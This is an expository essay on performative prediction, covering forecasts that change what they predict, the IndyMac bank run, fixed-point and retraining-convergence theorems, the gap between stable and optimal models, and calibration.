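# Theorems about agents that assume actions do not affect what is predicted

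## What does it mean for a decision to shape what is predicted?

A performative prediction changes the probability of what it predicts. For example, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a navigation service that forecasts a clear road, which leads drivers to switch to that road and congest it. They trace the concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative public forecast of the economy would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Machine learning researchers have had a theory of the effect since 2020.

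Decision theory has a version of the same difficulty. An agent weighs its options using the probabilities of outcomes, but its choice, or its known way of choosing, changes those probabilities. This matters for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because many of the field's most general conclusions come from theorems that assume the probabilities stay fixed while the agent forecasts or acts. The theorems use this assumption at different steps, and they differ in which of their conclusions still hold without it.

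### A bank and a letter

On 26 June 2008, US Senator Charles Schumer wrote to two federal regulators that he doubted the viability of IndyMac, a $32 billion mortgage lender in California. The letter became public. Over the next eleven business days, depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion, and on 11 July the bank's regulator closed it. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC* (2008) identifies the run that followed the letter as the immediate cause of the closure.

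Schumer had warned in writing that large withdrawals could leave the firm in "a disastrous financial situation", according to KPBS's *Senator's Warning May Have Doomed IndyMac* (2008). Before the bank failed, the analyst Jaret Seiberg said in National Mortgage News' *Schumer's IndyMac Queries Raise Eyebrows* that the public letters could themselves cause a run and a failure. After the first $100 million had left the bank, American Banker's *IndyMac* reported renewed concern about a self-fulfilling prophecy.

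Now suppose that someone had asked, on 25 June, how likely IndyMac was to close within three weeks. The answer depends on whether Schumer releases his letter. Suppose also that the person answering is a famous analyst whose forecast will be in the next morning's newspapers. A forecast of 5 percent might calm depositors, while 90 percent might have them queueing to withdraw their money. The question then has a definite answer for each forecast that depositors might read, but none until someone settles which forecast that will be.

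In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani separated private from public predictions for this reason. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the distinction, a private prediction has no causal power, while a public one can alter the course of events. To judge how likely an event is, a public forecaster therefore needs to know how people will react to the prediction, which a private forecaster can ignore.

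The evidence suggests that the letter mattered less than the story implies. John Reich, who ran the Office of Thrift Supervision, blamed the letter for triggering the bank's failure, but on whether it would have failed anyway, he said "We'll never know". The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) put the withdrawals at $1.55 billion and concluded that the run affected the timing of a failure whose underlying cause was years of unsound lending. Other officials had estimated in March 2008, three months before the letter, that the bank needed $2 billion to $3.5 billion of new money to survive.

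Robert Merton, the sociologist who popularised the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", reserved it for a belief that starts out false and comes true because people act on it. His textbook example is a purer case than IndyMac. As *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) recounts it, a false rumour of insolvency brings down a bank with fairly liquid assets. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, by the economists Diamond and Dybvig, gives a formal model of how this could happen. A bank's investments are worth much less if it has to end them early, so even a healthy bank can fail when too many depositors want their money at once.

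False rumours seem rarely to bring down sound banks. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. A run raised a bank's chance of failing within the year by 38 percentage points, from a base of under one percent. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59 percent of those that suffered a run failed, while the strongest tenth seldom did. The paper also identifies 53 runs that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion. These are the closest in the record to Merton's example, and only 11 percent of them ended in failure. A rumour can therefore change the chance of failure much more at some banks than at others.

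The strength of the reaction can also change with the technology. *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could accelerate deposit runs. The experts in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) thought that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia were obstacles for now.

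### One forecast, three reactions

Let p be the published probability that a certain bank will fail this month. The reaction function f gives the true probability f(p) that it fails once p is public. If nobody reacts, f is constant, and the forecaster only has to find one number, as in ordinary forecasting. Three other versions of f will serve as a running example.

In version A the forecast is self-fulfilling, with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. Depositors become frightened in proportion to the forecast they read, and each ten-point increase in the forecast adds six points to the true chance of failure. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives the general form, a weighted average of the forecast and the event's initial chance. Version A puts a weight of 0.6 on the forecast and starts from an even chance. A self-fulfilling forecast in this sense need not come true, since even a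 forecast of certain failure leads to failure only 80 percent of the time. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), on election betting markets, describes the same limited effect, in which a public forecast changes behaviour in ways that make the outcome more likely.

In version B the forecast is self-defeating, with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. The owners put in fresh capital if the forecast is high and do nothing if it is low. Correia and colleagues found that real banks that survived a run often did so with new money from owners or other investors. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes medical examples of both versions. Some hospital models flag patients as likely to be readmitted, so staff follow them up and keep them out of hospital. Other models forecast death, and a high figure can lead doctors to withdraw the treatment that was keeping the patient alive.

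In version C, the event happens exactly when p is below one half. For example, a regulator might rescue the bank whenever the published chance of failure is 50 percent or more, and otherwise let it fail.

| Version | Reaction function | True chance if the forecast is 0.1 | True chance if the forecast is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, self-fulfilling | f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| B, self-defeating | f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p | 0.82 | 0.18 |
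| C, threshold | f(p) = 1 if p < 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

### Three routes of influence

A forecast that influences depositors is one of three ways an agent can affect what it is reasoning about. The distinction matters because a theorem may hold for one and fail for another.

The most familiar way for a decision to shape what is predicted is through an action, which is a single thing that an agent does at a particular moment. An action changes the state of the world, as when an agent withdraws $50,000 and leaves the bank with less cash. Nearly every theory of decision allows for this. The usual model is a table of probabilities with a row for each combination of situation and action, giving the chances of whatever may come next. The agent's choice of action determines which row applies but doesn't change the table.

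The world may also respond to the agent's policy, its full rule for choosing actions. A car's policy might include braking whenever another car noses in, whereas braking now, at this junction, is a single action. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, show the difference with self-driving cars. Suppose that engineers test a car by letting it choose at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers can't tell which style it is using, so they treat it the same way every day. Careful days bring fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so the engineers conclude that careful driving is better. The company then releases a fleet of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn this, cut in front of the cars and stop giving way to them. Journeys become much longer than the experiment suggested, and part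 of the safety gain disappears. The experiment accurately measured the effect of careful actions, but not the effect of being known to be careful, because other drivers couldn't tell when the test car was being careful.

A published forecast belongs with policies here, even though publishing is an act, because it is what the theorist evaluates. A theorem about forecasters typically takes the chance of the event as given and asks how good various reports would be. But if readers react, the chance of the event depends on the report, just as the set of drivers depends on the car company's policy. In both cases, the table of probabilities changes with what the theorist is evaluating.

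The last route runs through data: an agent's conduct can determine what it later learns from. Fybish and Susnjak mention lenders, whose later records may cover only the loans that they approved. Say that 95 percent of the applicants from some town would repay, and that the lender's model puts the figure at 60 percent. The lender turns them all down. Next year's records contain no borrowers from the town, so nothing in them can correct the estimate. No applicant has become more or less reliable. The lender has simply stopped looking. A different thing happens in the loan example of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, the founding paper of the field. There the bank grants the loan at a high interest rate, and the rate itself makes default more likely. (The field's main mathematical device, the distribution map, takes a deployed model to the distribution of data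 that the world then produces, and it can represent either effect.)

The fleet of careful cars would show all three. When a car brakes, the driver behind slows down. Other drivers cut in because they know how such cars behave. The company's logs fill with the situations that careful driving leads to.

### How a theorem can allow one route and exclude another

The standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is the Markov decision process. Its transition function T(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next state when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent's policy, its general way of choosing actions, can affect the next state only through the action taken, so two agents with different policies who take the same action in the same state face the same probabilities. Bell and colleagues instead write T(s, a, π), where π is the policy, and let the rewards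 depend on π as well. This change is enough to break several standard results. The environment is called fixed in the first model and policy-dependent in the second. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) lists the fixed environment as the standard assumption of the field.

The same pattern appears in work on the foundations of rational choice. In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011), the agent's action may affect the event it is betting on. The paper compares two actions by comparing the environments that would result from them. But each environment is still a fixed function from sequences of actions to what the agent observes, and it does not include the agent's reputation for choosing one way or the other.

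So one has to check by what path the agents in a theorem affect the world, as well as whether they affect it.

### Measures and definitions

Regret is how far an agent's result falls short of the best result available under a stated comparison. In reinforcement learning it is usually cumulative, as in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026). Take a gambler with two slot machines that pay 60 and 50 cents a pull on average. If she pulls the worse machine 30 times in 100, her expected regret is 30 times 10 cents, or $3. The choice of comparison matters if the casino adjusts the machines to its customers' habits. "What she would have won on the better machine" could then mean her winnings with the payouts as they were, or with the payouts the casino would have set for a customer who only ever played that machine.

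Forecasts are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. If it rains on 70 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 70 percent chance of rain, she is calibrated at that value. When predictions are performative, meaning that they influence what they predict, using them can change the frequencies. A bank may correctly find that 10 percent of a certain group of borrowers defaulted in the past, and so charge the next such group more. If the higher charge causes 15 percent to default, the bank's model fits the old records but is wrong about the loans it now makes.

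The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 0.7 regardless of the forecast, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 each have an expected score of 0.22.

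A fixed point is a forecast that is correct after people have reacted to it, so that f(p) = p. For example, if a radio station announces a 30 percent chance of a jam on the bridge and some listeners change their route as a result, the forecast is a fixed point if the chance of a jam is then 30 percent.

Ratifiability is the closest counterpart for choices. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best assuming the agent has made it. Philosophers illustrate this with the story Death in Damascus, which Bell and colleagues adapt. A man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who can predict the man's policy, will wait wherever he expects to find him. If the man settles on either city, Death will be there and the other city will look better, so neither plan is ratifiable. Tossing a fair coin is ratifiable, because Death is then equally likely to be in either city and the man has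 no reason to prefer one over the other.

A causal influence diagram shows a decision problem as a set of nodes joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one thing directly affects another. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses squares for decisions, circles for chance events and diamonds for utility, the quantity that the agent is trying to maximize. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a recommendation system. The decision is which posts to show, the chance node is the user's opinion, and the utility is the number of clicks. Arrows run from the posts to the opinion and from both to the clicks. An arrow into a decision instead marks something that the agent can observe before choosing.

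Forecasting fits the same format. The decision is the forecast, the chance node is the bank's failure, and the utility is the forecaster's score. In an ordinary forecasting problem, the forecast and the failure each have an arrow into the score, and no arrow connects them to each other. If the forecast is performative, there is also an arrow from the forecast to the failure. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) uses this structure, with the prediction as a direct cause of the outcome.

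Influence through policy is harder to show in a diagram. In the diagrams of *Agent Incentives*, a policy affects other variables only through the decision it produces, so anything that isn't downstream of the decision has the same probability under every policy. This doesn't hold for the timid cars, because other drivers' habits depend on the car's policy even though they form before the car reaches the junction. To show this dependence, the diagram would need a separate node for the policy or for the drivers' knowledge of it.

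### Why alignment researchers want theorems

Much of alignment research concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Experiments on present models are informative, but their findings may not carry over to other architectures or training methods. A theorem covers every agent that meets its conditions, however the agent is built. If all sufficiently capable agents must have some property, researchers can plan for it without knowing how those agents will work. Everitt, Carey and colleagues derive incentives from only the objective and the causal structure of the environment. Bell and colleagues prove their main result for any learner of a broad type that ends up with accurate estimates and acts on them.

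The drawback is that the theorems depend entirely on their conditions. Some conditions are in the statement of a theorem, where a reader will look for them. Others are implicit in the notation, such as the missing third argument of T(s, a), and are easy to accept without noticing.

The results at issue fall into a handful of families:

- Fixed-point theorems give conditions under which a public forecast can be correct.
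- Calibration theorems describe forecasting methods whose probabilities match the observed frequencies in the long run.
- Results on proper scoring rules identify ways of grading forecasts under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting her true belief.
- Dutch book and accuracy arguments derive the axioms of probability from the sure losses, or the needless inaccuracy, of anyone who violates them.
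- Coherence theorems about choice derive the maximisation of expected utility from axioms about preference.
- The good regulator theorem connects successful control of a system with having a model of it.
- World-model theorems infer, from an agent's competence at a wide enough range of tasks, that it contains a predictive model of its environment.
- Convergence and regret theorems in reinforcement learning state how close a learner comes to the best policy for its environment.

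## Can a forecast come true once people react to it?

Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics could never by themselves give a sound public forecast of the economy, because the forecast would change the economy. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he believed that this problem affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions about nature. Predicting a lunar eclipse, for example, does not change when it happens.

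One of Morgenstern's examples was Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to ride to Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, which gives Holmes a reason to go to Dover after all, and the reasoning continues without end. Anyone who publicly predicted Holmes's stop would give him a reason to choose the other one.

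A public forecast may well change the outcome and still be right. A forecaster who understands how people will react can look for a number that is right after they have reacted to it. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani showed that such a number can exist for prices. Herbert Simon showed the same for elections, where voters may flock to the candidate whom a poll puts ahead (a bandwagon effect) or rally to the one behind (an underdog effect). Both results depend on the outcome varying continuously with the prediction.

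### Crossing the diagonal

For a single probability, a continuous reaction function always allows a forecast that matches the true chance. Let f(p) be the true chance once p is published, and let g(p) = f(p) − p. Since f(p) is between 0 and 1, g(0) = f(0) can't be negative and g(1) = f(1) − 1 can't be positive. Because g is continuous, it must equal zero at some p between 0 and 1 inclusive, and there f(p) = p. For a forecast with many parts, such as the prices of many goods, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

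In version A of the bank example, solving p = 0.2 + 0.6p gives p = 0.5. In version B, solving p = 0.9 − 0.8p also gives 0.5. A newspaper that prints 50 percent is therefore right in both versions, although the forecast frightens depositors in A and prompts the owners to act in B.

Version C has no fixed point. Any forecast below one half makes failure certain, and any forecast of one half or higher makes it impossible, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. The graph of f jumps from above the diagonal to below it at p = 0.5. Holmes's case also has no fixed point, because he can only go to Dover or not.

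Jumps like this arise when a decision-maker acts on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Among public school students in Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. But if a thousand depositors each have their own cutoff, a small rise in the forecast frightens only a few more of them, so their total reaction is close to continuous.

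*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) narrowed Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 result. Using a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, Jordan found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that the 1954 proofs also do not show how to find the right forecast. A forecaster who needs only one probability can find it easily if she can try several times. She publishes 0.5 and sees whether the event happens more or less often. If it happens more often, some fixed point lies above 0.5, so she tries 0.75 next, and each further trial halves the range. No such simple search works for a forecast with thousands of parts.

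### Merton, Buck and Lucas

The proof guarantees at least one correct forecast, but there may be several. Suppose f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, so that depositors hardly react to a low forecast and nearly all of them run after a high one. Then 0, 0.5 and 1 are all fixed points, so a forecast that the bank is certain to fail would come true, as would a forecast that it is certain to survive.

Merton's 1948 essay pointed out that after a rumour has destroyed a sound bank, the people who spread it can cite the failure as proof that they were right from the start. With this reaction function, a forecaster who always predicts ruin and one who always predicts survival both have perfect records, so neither record is evidence of insight into banks.

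In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck analysed what makes a prediction reflexive, meaning that it affects its own truth. By his test, a prediction is reflexive if it would have turned out differently had it circulated differently or not at all. An accurate prediction can still be reflexive. Suppose that in version B the owners are as idle without a forecast as they are after a forecast of zero. The chance of failure is then 90 percent if nobody publishes a forecast and 50 percent if the newspaper prints a forecast of 50 percent. The printed forecast is exactly right, but it has also lowered the chance of failure by 40 percentage points. Nobody could discover this from the newspaper's record of accuracy, because the record doesn't include months without a forecast.

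The reaction function f may change once a forecaster starts using it. The economist Robert Lucas raised a similar problem in 1976 about relations that economists had estimated from past data and used to advise governments, such as the one between inflation and unemployment. He argued that these relations depended on what people expected under the old policies and would shift once a government adopted new ones. Likewise, a forecaster may have estimated f from the reactions of readers who took her figures at face value. If they learn that she now adjusts her figures to allow for their reactions, they may respond differently to the same number. She would then be publishing the fixed point of a reaction function that no longer applies.

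### From one number to a deployed model

A machine learning model makes a separate prediction for each person or case, so its designers choose a rule with adjustable parameters, written θ, instead of a single number. In ordinary supervised learning, they look for the θ with the lowest average loss (a measure of error such as the Brier score) on data from a fixed distribution. They expect the model to do about as well in use as it did on similar data in testing, because they assume that deploying it doesn't change the distribution. If it does, the best model for the old data may not be the best for the new.

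Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with the distribution map, written D, so that each model θ has its own distribution D(θ). The measure of a model is then its performative risk:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss. The parameters appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the data. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this one produces. Anyone who retrained a stable model on its own data would get the same model back.

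For a single probability and the Brier score, a stable model is a fixed point, since the best constant forecast for a given body of data is the observed frequency. Stability guarantees less for other models. A machine learning model may have no setting of θ that is right about everyone, in which case a stable model is only the best available fit to the data that result from its use, and it may still be wrong about many people. The economists of the 1950s, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe, instead assumed that a forecaster could predict perfectly in private.

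### Why retraining converges

When data shift, companies usually retrain: they fit the model to the newest data, deploy it, and repeat. The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which this procedure converges to a unique stable model, whatever model it starts from. The condition is ε < γ/β, and it involves three constants:

- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the distributions that they produce are at most εd apart. The theorem measures the gap between distributions by the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no event, it is the difference between the two chances.
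- β is the smoothness of the loss. If a data point moves by one unit, the slope of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β. The theorem also requires the same bound when θ moves by one unit.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss. As θ moves by one unit, the slope of the loss rises by at least γ, so the loss has the shape of a bowl with no flat stretches.

The reason is a chain of three bounds. Start with two deployed models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd. At the parameters that fit the first body of data best, the slope of the average loss is zero. Switching to the other body of data changes that slope by at most βεd. But the slope rises by at least γ for each unit of distance, so the best fit to the new data can be at most βεd/γ away. One round of retraining has therefore multiplied the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below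 one, every round brings all possible starting points closer together, and they close in on a single model. (This last step is Banach's fixed-point theorem. For simplicity, it leaves out the case where the best fit lies on the boundary of the allowed parameters, which the full proof covers.)

In the bank example, the slope of the Brier score is 2(p − outcome), so β and γ both equal 2 and the condition reduces to ε < 1. Version A has ε = 0.6 and version B has ε = 0.8. Version C has no finite ε, because an arbitrarily small change in the forecast can change the chance of failure from 1 to 0.

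Suppose the forecaster covers many similar banks and retrains once a month by publishing last month's failure rate as her new forecast. She starts at 0.9. The table also includes the rule f(p) = 1 − p, which is self-defeating like version B but a little steeper.

| Reaction function | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
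| B, f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| f(p) = 1 − p | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C, threshold | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In version A the forecast moves steadily towards 0.5, while in version B it overshoots 0.5 each round, by less each time. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives an exact formula for linear reactions like these: each round multiplies the gap to the fixed point by the slope of f. The forecast comes within one percentage point of 0.5 after eight rounds in version A and seventeen in version B. With f(p) = 1 − p the slope is −1, so the gap never shrinks.

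### When the reaction is too strong

The rule f(p) = 1 − p is continuous and has a fixed point at 0.5, so a correct forecast exists, but retraining never reaches it from any other starting point. With a steeper rule, retraining can move the forecast further away. If the true chance is 1.1 − 1.2p, cut off at 0 and 1, and a forecaster starts at 0.51, her distance from 0.5 grows by a fifth each month until her forecasts alternate between 0 and 1.

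Even when a model influences outcomes only weakly, retraining can fail to settle if the loss has the wrong shape. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is always εθ, and the loss is the outcome times βθ. For any nonzero outcome, this loss is a sloped straight line in θ, so it is lowest at one end of the range. If the deployed θ is positive, the outcome is positive and retraining moves θ to −1. The outcome is then negative, so the next round moves θ to 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever, however small ε is. The only stable model is θ = 0, and retraining never reaches it from any other starting point.

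One remedy is to add curvature, which Hardt does with regularisation, a penalty on large predictions. With a penalty of strength δ on the squared forecast, the retrained forecast is f(p)/(1 + δ), which is less steep than f(p). For f(p) = 1 − p and δ = 1, a forecast that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.05, 0.475, 0.26 and 0.37, and eventually settles at one third. But that forecast is wrong, because the true chance is two thirds when the forecast is one third.

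Hardt shows how to correct for this if the reaction is linear. The first two changes in the forecast are −0.85 and +0.425, so each change is −0.5 times the one before. Multiplying this ratio by 1 + δ gives the true slope of the reaction, −1, and some algebra then gives the fixed point, 0.5. The forecaster can stop after two rounds and publish 0.5.

Hardt's broader claim covers cases such as a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video and shows the videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. If watch time also depends even slightly on a video's quality, retraining with a suitable penalty (regularisation) converges to predictions proportional to quality, however strong the site's influence. The ranking is then right, even though the predicted times may be wrong. This result assumes that the influence is equally strong for every video.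 If it varies, the ranking may be wrong too. However, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that regularisation can remove the meaningful stable points.

Anagnostides and colleagues show that even methods cleverer than retraining are limited. Once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model to high enough precision is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Researchers think an efficient algorithm for that is unlikely to exist. The proof uses a quadratic loss and a linear reaction, as in the bank example. The problem is hard because there are many parameters and their values are limited. Without the limits, one could find the stable point by solving a system of linear equations.

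### Choosing a model at random

Farina and Perdomo avoid these obstacles by letting the forecaster keep several models and choose among them at random. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. A stable mixture always exists, even for version C, and many standard learning methods find one.

A forecaster in version C could publish the average of all past failure rates instead of only the latest. Starting from 0.9, she would publish 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, while the banks all survive one month and all fail the next. Her average Brier score would approach 0.25, which is what a constant forecast of 0.5 would have scored on the same record, and no constant forecast would have done better. So in the long run, a random choice among her forecasts is close to stable.

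The general theorem covers every no-regret method, meaning one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Regret here is how much worse the deployed models did than the best single model would have done on the same data, which came from deploying those models. A method with low regret therefore meets the definition of a stable mixture, apart from sampling error, and the proof needs no assumption about how the world reacts.

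The forecaster in version C still misleads her readers every month. Every bank fails when she publishes 0.4, and none fail when she publishes 0.5. Her forecasts are reasonable only when compared with constant forecasts on a record she helped to create. Perdomo shows that efficient methods can also achieve calibration, a more demanding standard, however people react.

In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) note that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. They therefore give a method that needs fewer deployments. Making the error ten times smaller multiplies the number of deployments under their earlier method but only adds to it under the new one. They also prove that when εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the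 models in such a mixture gives a single stable model. This includes the borderline case of exactly 1, where plain retraining can cycle forever.

### Stable is not the same as best

Stability is a modest goal. A stable model performs better than other models on the data it produces, but those models would have produced different data and might have performed better on that data.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The coin has a visible mark, + or −, and the chance of heads depends on both the mark and the forecast. For a coin marked +, the model's forecast is 0.5 + θ, and the true chance of heads is then 0.5 + μ + εθ. For a coin marked −, the terms after 0.5 are subtracted instead of added. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

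When μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable model forecasts 64.3 percent for a coin marked +, and the true chance is then also 64.3 percent. The optimal model forecasts 75 percent, but the true chance is then only 67.5 percent. The optimal model still has the lower expected Brier score, 0.225 against 0.230. Its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the score by more than the 7.5-point error raises it.

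Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of lowering the loss "learning" and "steering". Learning fits the model to the world as it is, while steering changes the world so that the model's predictions do well. Ordinary machine learning leaves out steering because it treats the data as fixed.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close when influence is weak. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. This might suggest that a company can retrain until the model stops changing and accept the result.

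*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that L can be so large that the bound is uninformative, and that retraining can converge to the worst model. In the paper's example, the outcome z is always εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². For fixed data, the best fit is θ = βz/γ, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ. When that factor is below one, θ shrinks to 0, the stable point, which is consistent with the convergence theorem. But substituting z = εθ into the loss gives a performative risk of (γ/2 − εβ)θ². If ε is greater than γ/(2β), the coefficient of θ² is negative and the risk is highest at θ = 0. So whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining converges to the worst model. The gap between that model and the best one can be arbitrarily large if the range of θ is wide enough.

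This also happens with an ordinary loss, the Brier score, in version A of the bank example, where ε is 0.6 and lies between γ/2β = 0.5 and γ/β = 1. The performative risk is 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, where retraining ends up, and lowest at p = 0 and p = 1. Announcing that failure is impossible reassures depositors and lowers the chance of failure to 20 percent, while announcing that it is certain raises the chance to 80 percent. Both forecasts have the same expected loss, so a designer who cared only about the loss would have no reason to prefer the first, under which most of the banks survive.

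The direction of the reaction matters as well as its strength. Version B has a larger ε than version A, but its performative risk is 0.9 − 2.6p + 2.6p², which is lowest at p = 0.5. The stable forecast is also optimal here, but only because the fixed point happens to be 0.5. Miller and colleagues prove that, under a further condition on the distribution map, the performative risk is always convex when ε is at most γ/2β, so a search that keeps moving toward lower risk will find the optimum. For some kinds of reaction, the risk is convex however large ε is. One of their examples is an election in which the forecast of a large margin discourages people from voting. Version C has an optimum at 0.5, even though it has no stable point.

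It is also harder to tell whether a model is optimal than whether it is stable. To check for stability, a company can deploy a model, collect data and see whether any other model fits them better. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking for optimality requires knowing how well every other model would do on the data its own deployment would produce. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest that the company first deploy a range of models to estimate the distribution map, and then choose the model that does best according to the estimate. This works only if the estimated map resembles the real one.

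### What nobody has measured

The theory has grown quickly, but little evidence exists about the reactions it describes. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. Making one would require deploying many different models on real people, which is expensive and sometimes unethical. The dataset would also cover only the models that someone had tried.

Researchers usually take real records and simulate how people react. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, began with real credit data and assumed that every applicant would adjust features such as the number of open credit lines to get a better score. The size of the adjustments was proportional to ε, which the researchers chose. An experiment like this can confirm that retraining converges when ε is small, but it can't show whether ε is small for actual borrowers.

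The basic model also assumes that the world finishes reacting before the next round begins. Traffic may settle within hours of a new route forecast, but borrowers may need years to learn how a lender's model works. If each round took two years, the seventeen rounds of version B would take 34 years. Some extensions let the data depend on the previous state of the world as well as on the current model, which brings the problem closer to reinforcement learning. Kehrenberg and colleagues conclude that retraining until convergence seems practical only when there is a simulation of people's reactions that is easy to run.

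The condition ε < γ/β also raises practical doubts. Farina and Perdomo call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice", partly because so many decisions depend on cutoffs. Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works and found that practitioners had no straightforward way to judge how strongly a given model affects its own data. They offer a matrix that sorts uses by the strength and impact of the effect, to guide how much intervention each one needs.

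A company that has deployed only one model can't estimate ε from its records, because they only show how people react to that model. Hardt's method for linear reactions needs three successive versions and requires the reaction to stay the same from one version to the next. If the world is also changing for other reasons, comparing the versions doesn't show how much of the change the model caused.

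## Does calibration survive, and is it still worth having?

A forecaster who knows nothing about how her readers react can still make her forecasts match the frequencies, at least in a slightly weakened sense. This is possible even in version C of the bank example, where no single forecast is ever right, because calibration is measured over a long record, in which errors in opposite directions can cancel.

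Calibrated forecasts are useful to people who know nothing else about the forecaster. Suppose a traveller lands in an unfamiliar city and hears that the chance of rain is 70 percent. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, point out that if the city's forecasts are calibrated, she can apply the rule she uses at home, such as taking an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 20 percent. Otherwise she would first have to study the local record. They also describe a large online retailer whose sales forecasts were uncalibrated, so its buyers had learned to order more than was forecast. When the company switched to a calibrated and much more accurate model, it lost money until the buyers adjusted.

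### Dawid's theorem and Oakes's objection

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a Bayesian must be certain she will be calibrated in the long run. In his theorem, she assigns a probability to every possible sequence of wet and dry days, and forecasts each day's rain by conditioning on what has happened so far. She must also be certain of long-run calibration on any subset of days that she picks out using only the past, such as days that follow a storm.

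The proof uses her daily error, which is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast. Under her own probabilities, this error averages zero given everything that came before it, so its average over a long run of days goes to zero, like winnings in a fair casino. If she also reports the correct conditional probability every day, her calibration error will in fact be low, as Foster and Vohra (2011) note in *Calibration*.

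If the forecast has influence, "everything that came before" includes the forecast itself, so the forecaster must report the chance of the event given that she has published that number. In version A, printing 0.2 raises the true chance of failure to 0.32, so a forecaster who keeps printing 0.2 has an average error of 0.12. If she knows the reaction function, she can print 0.5 and Dawid's argument holds. In version C, she can't believe any number once she has printed it, so she can't satisfy the theorem's premise.

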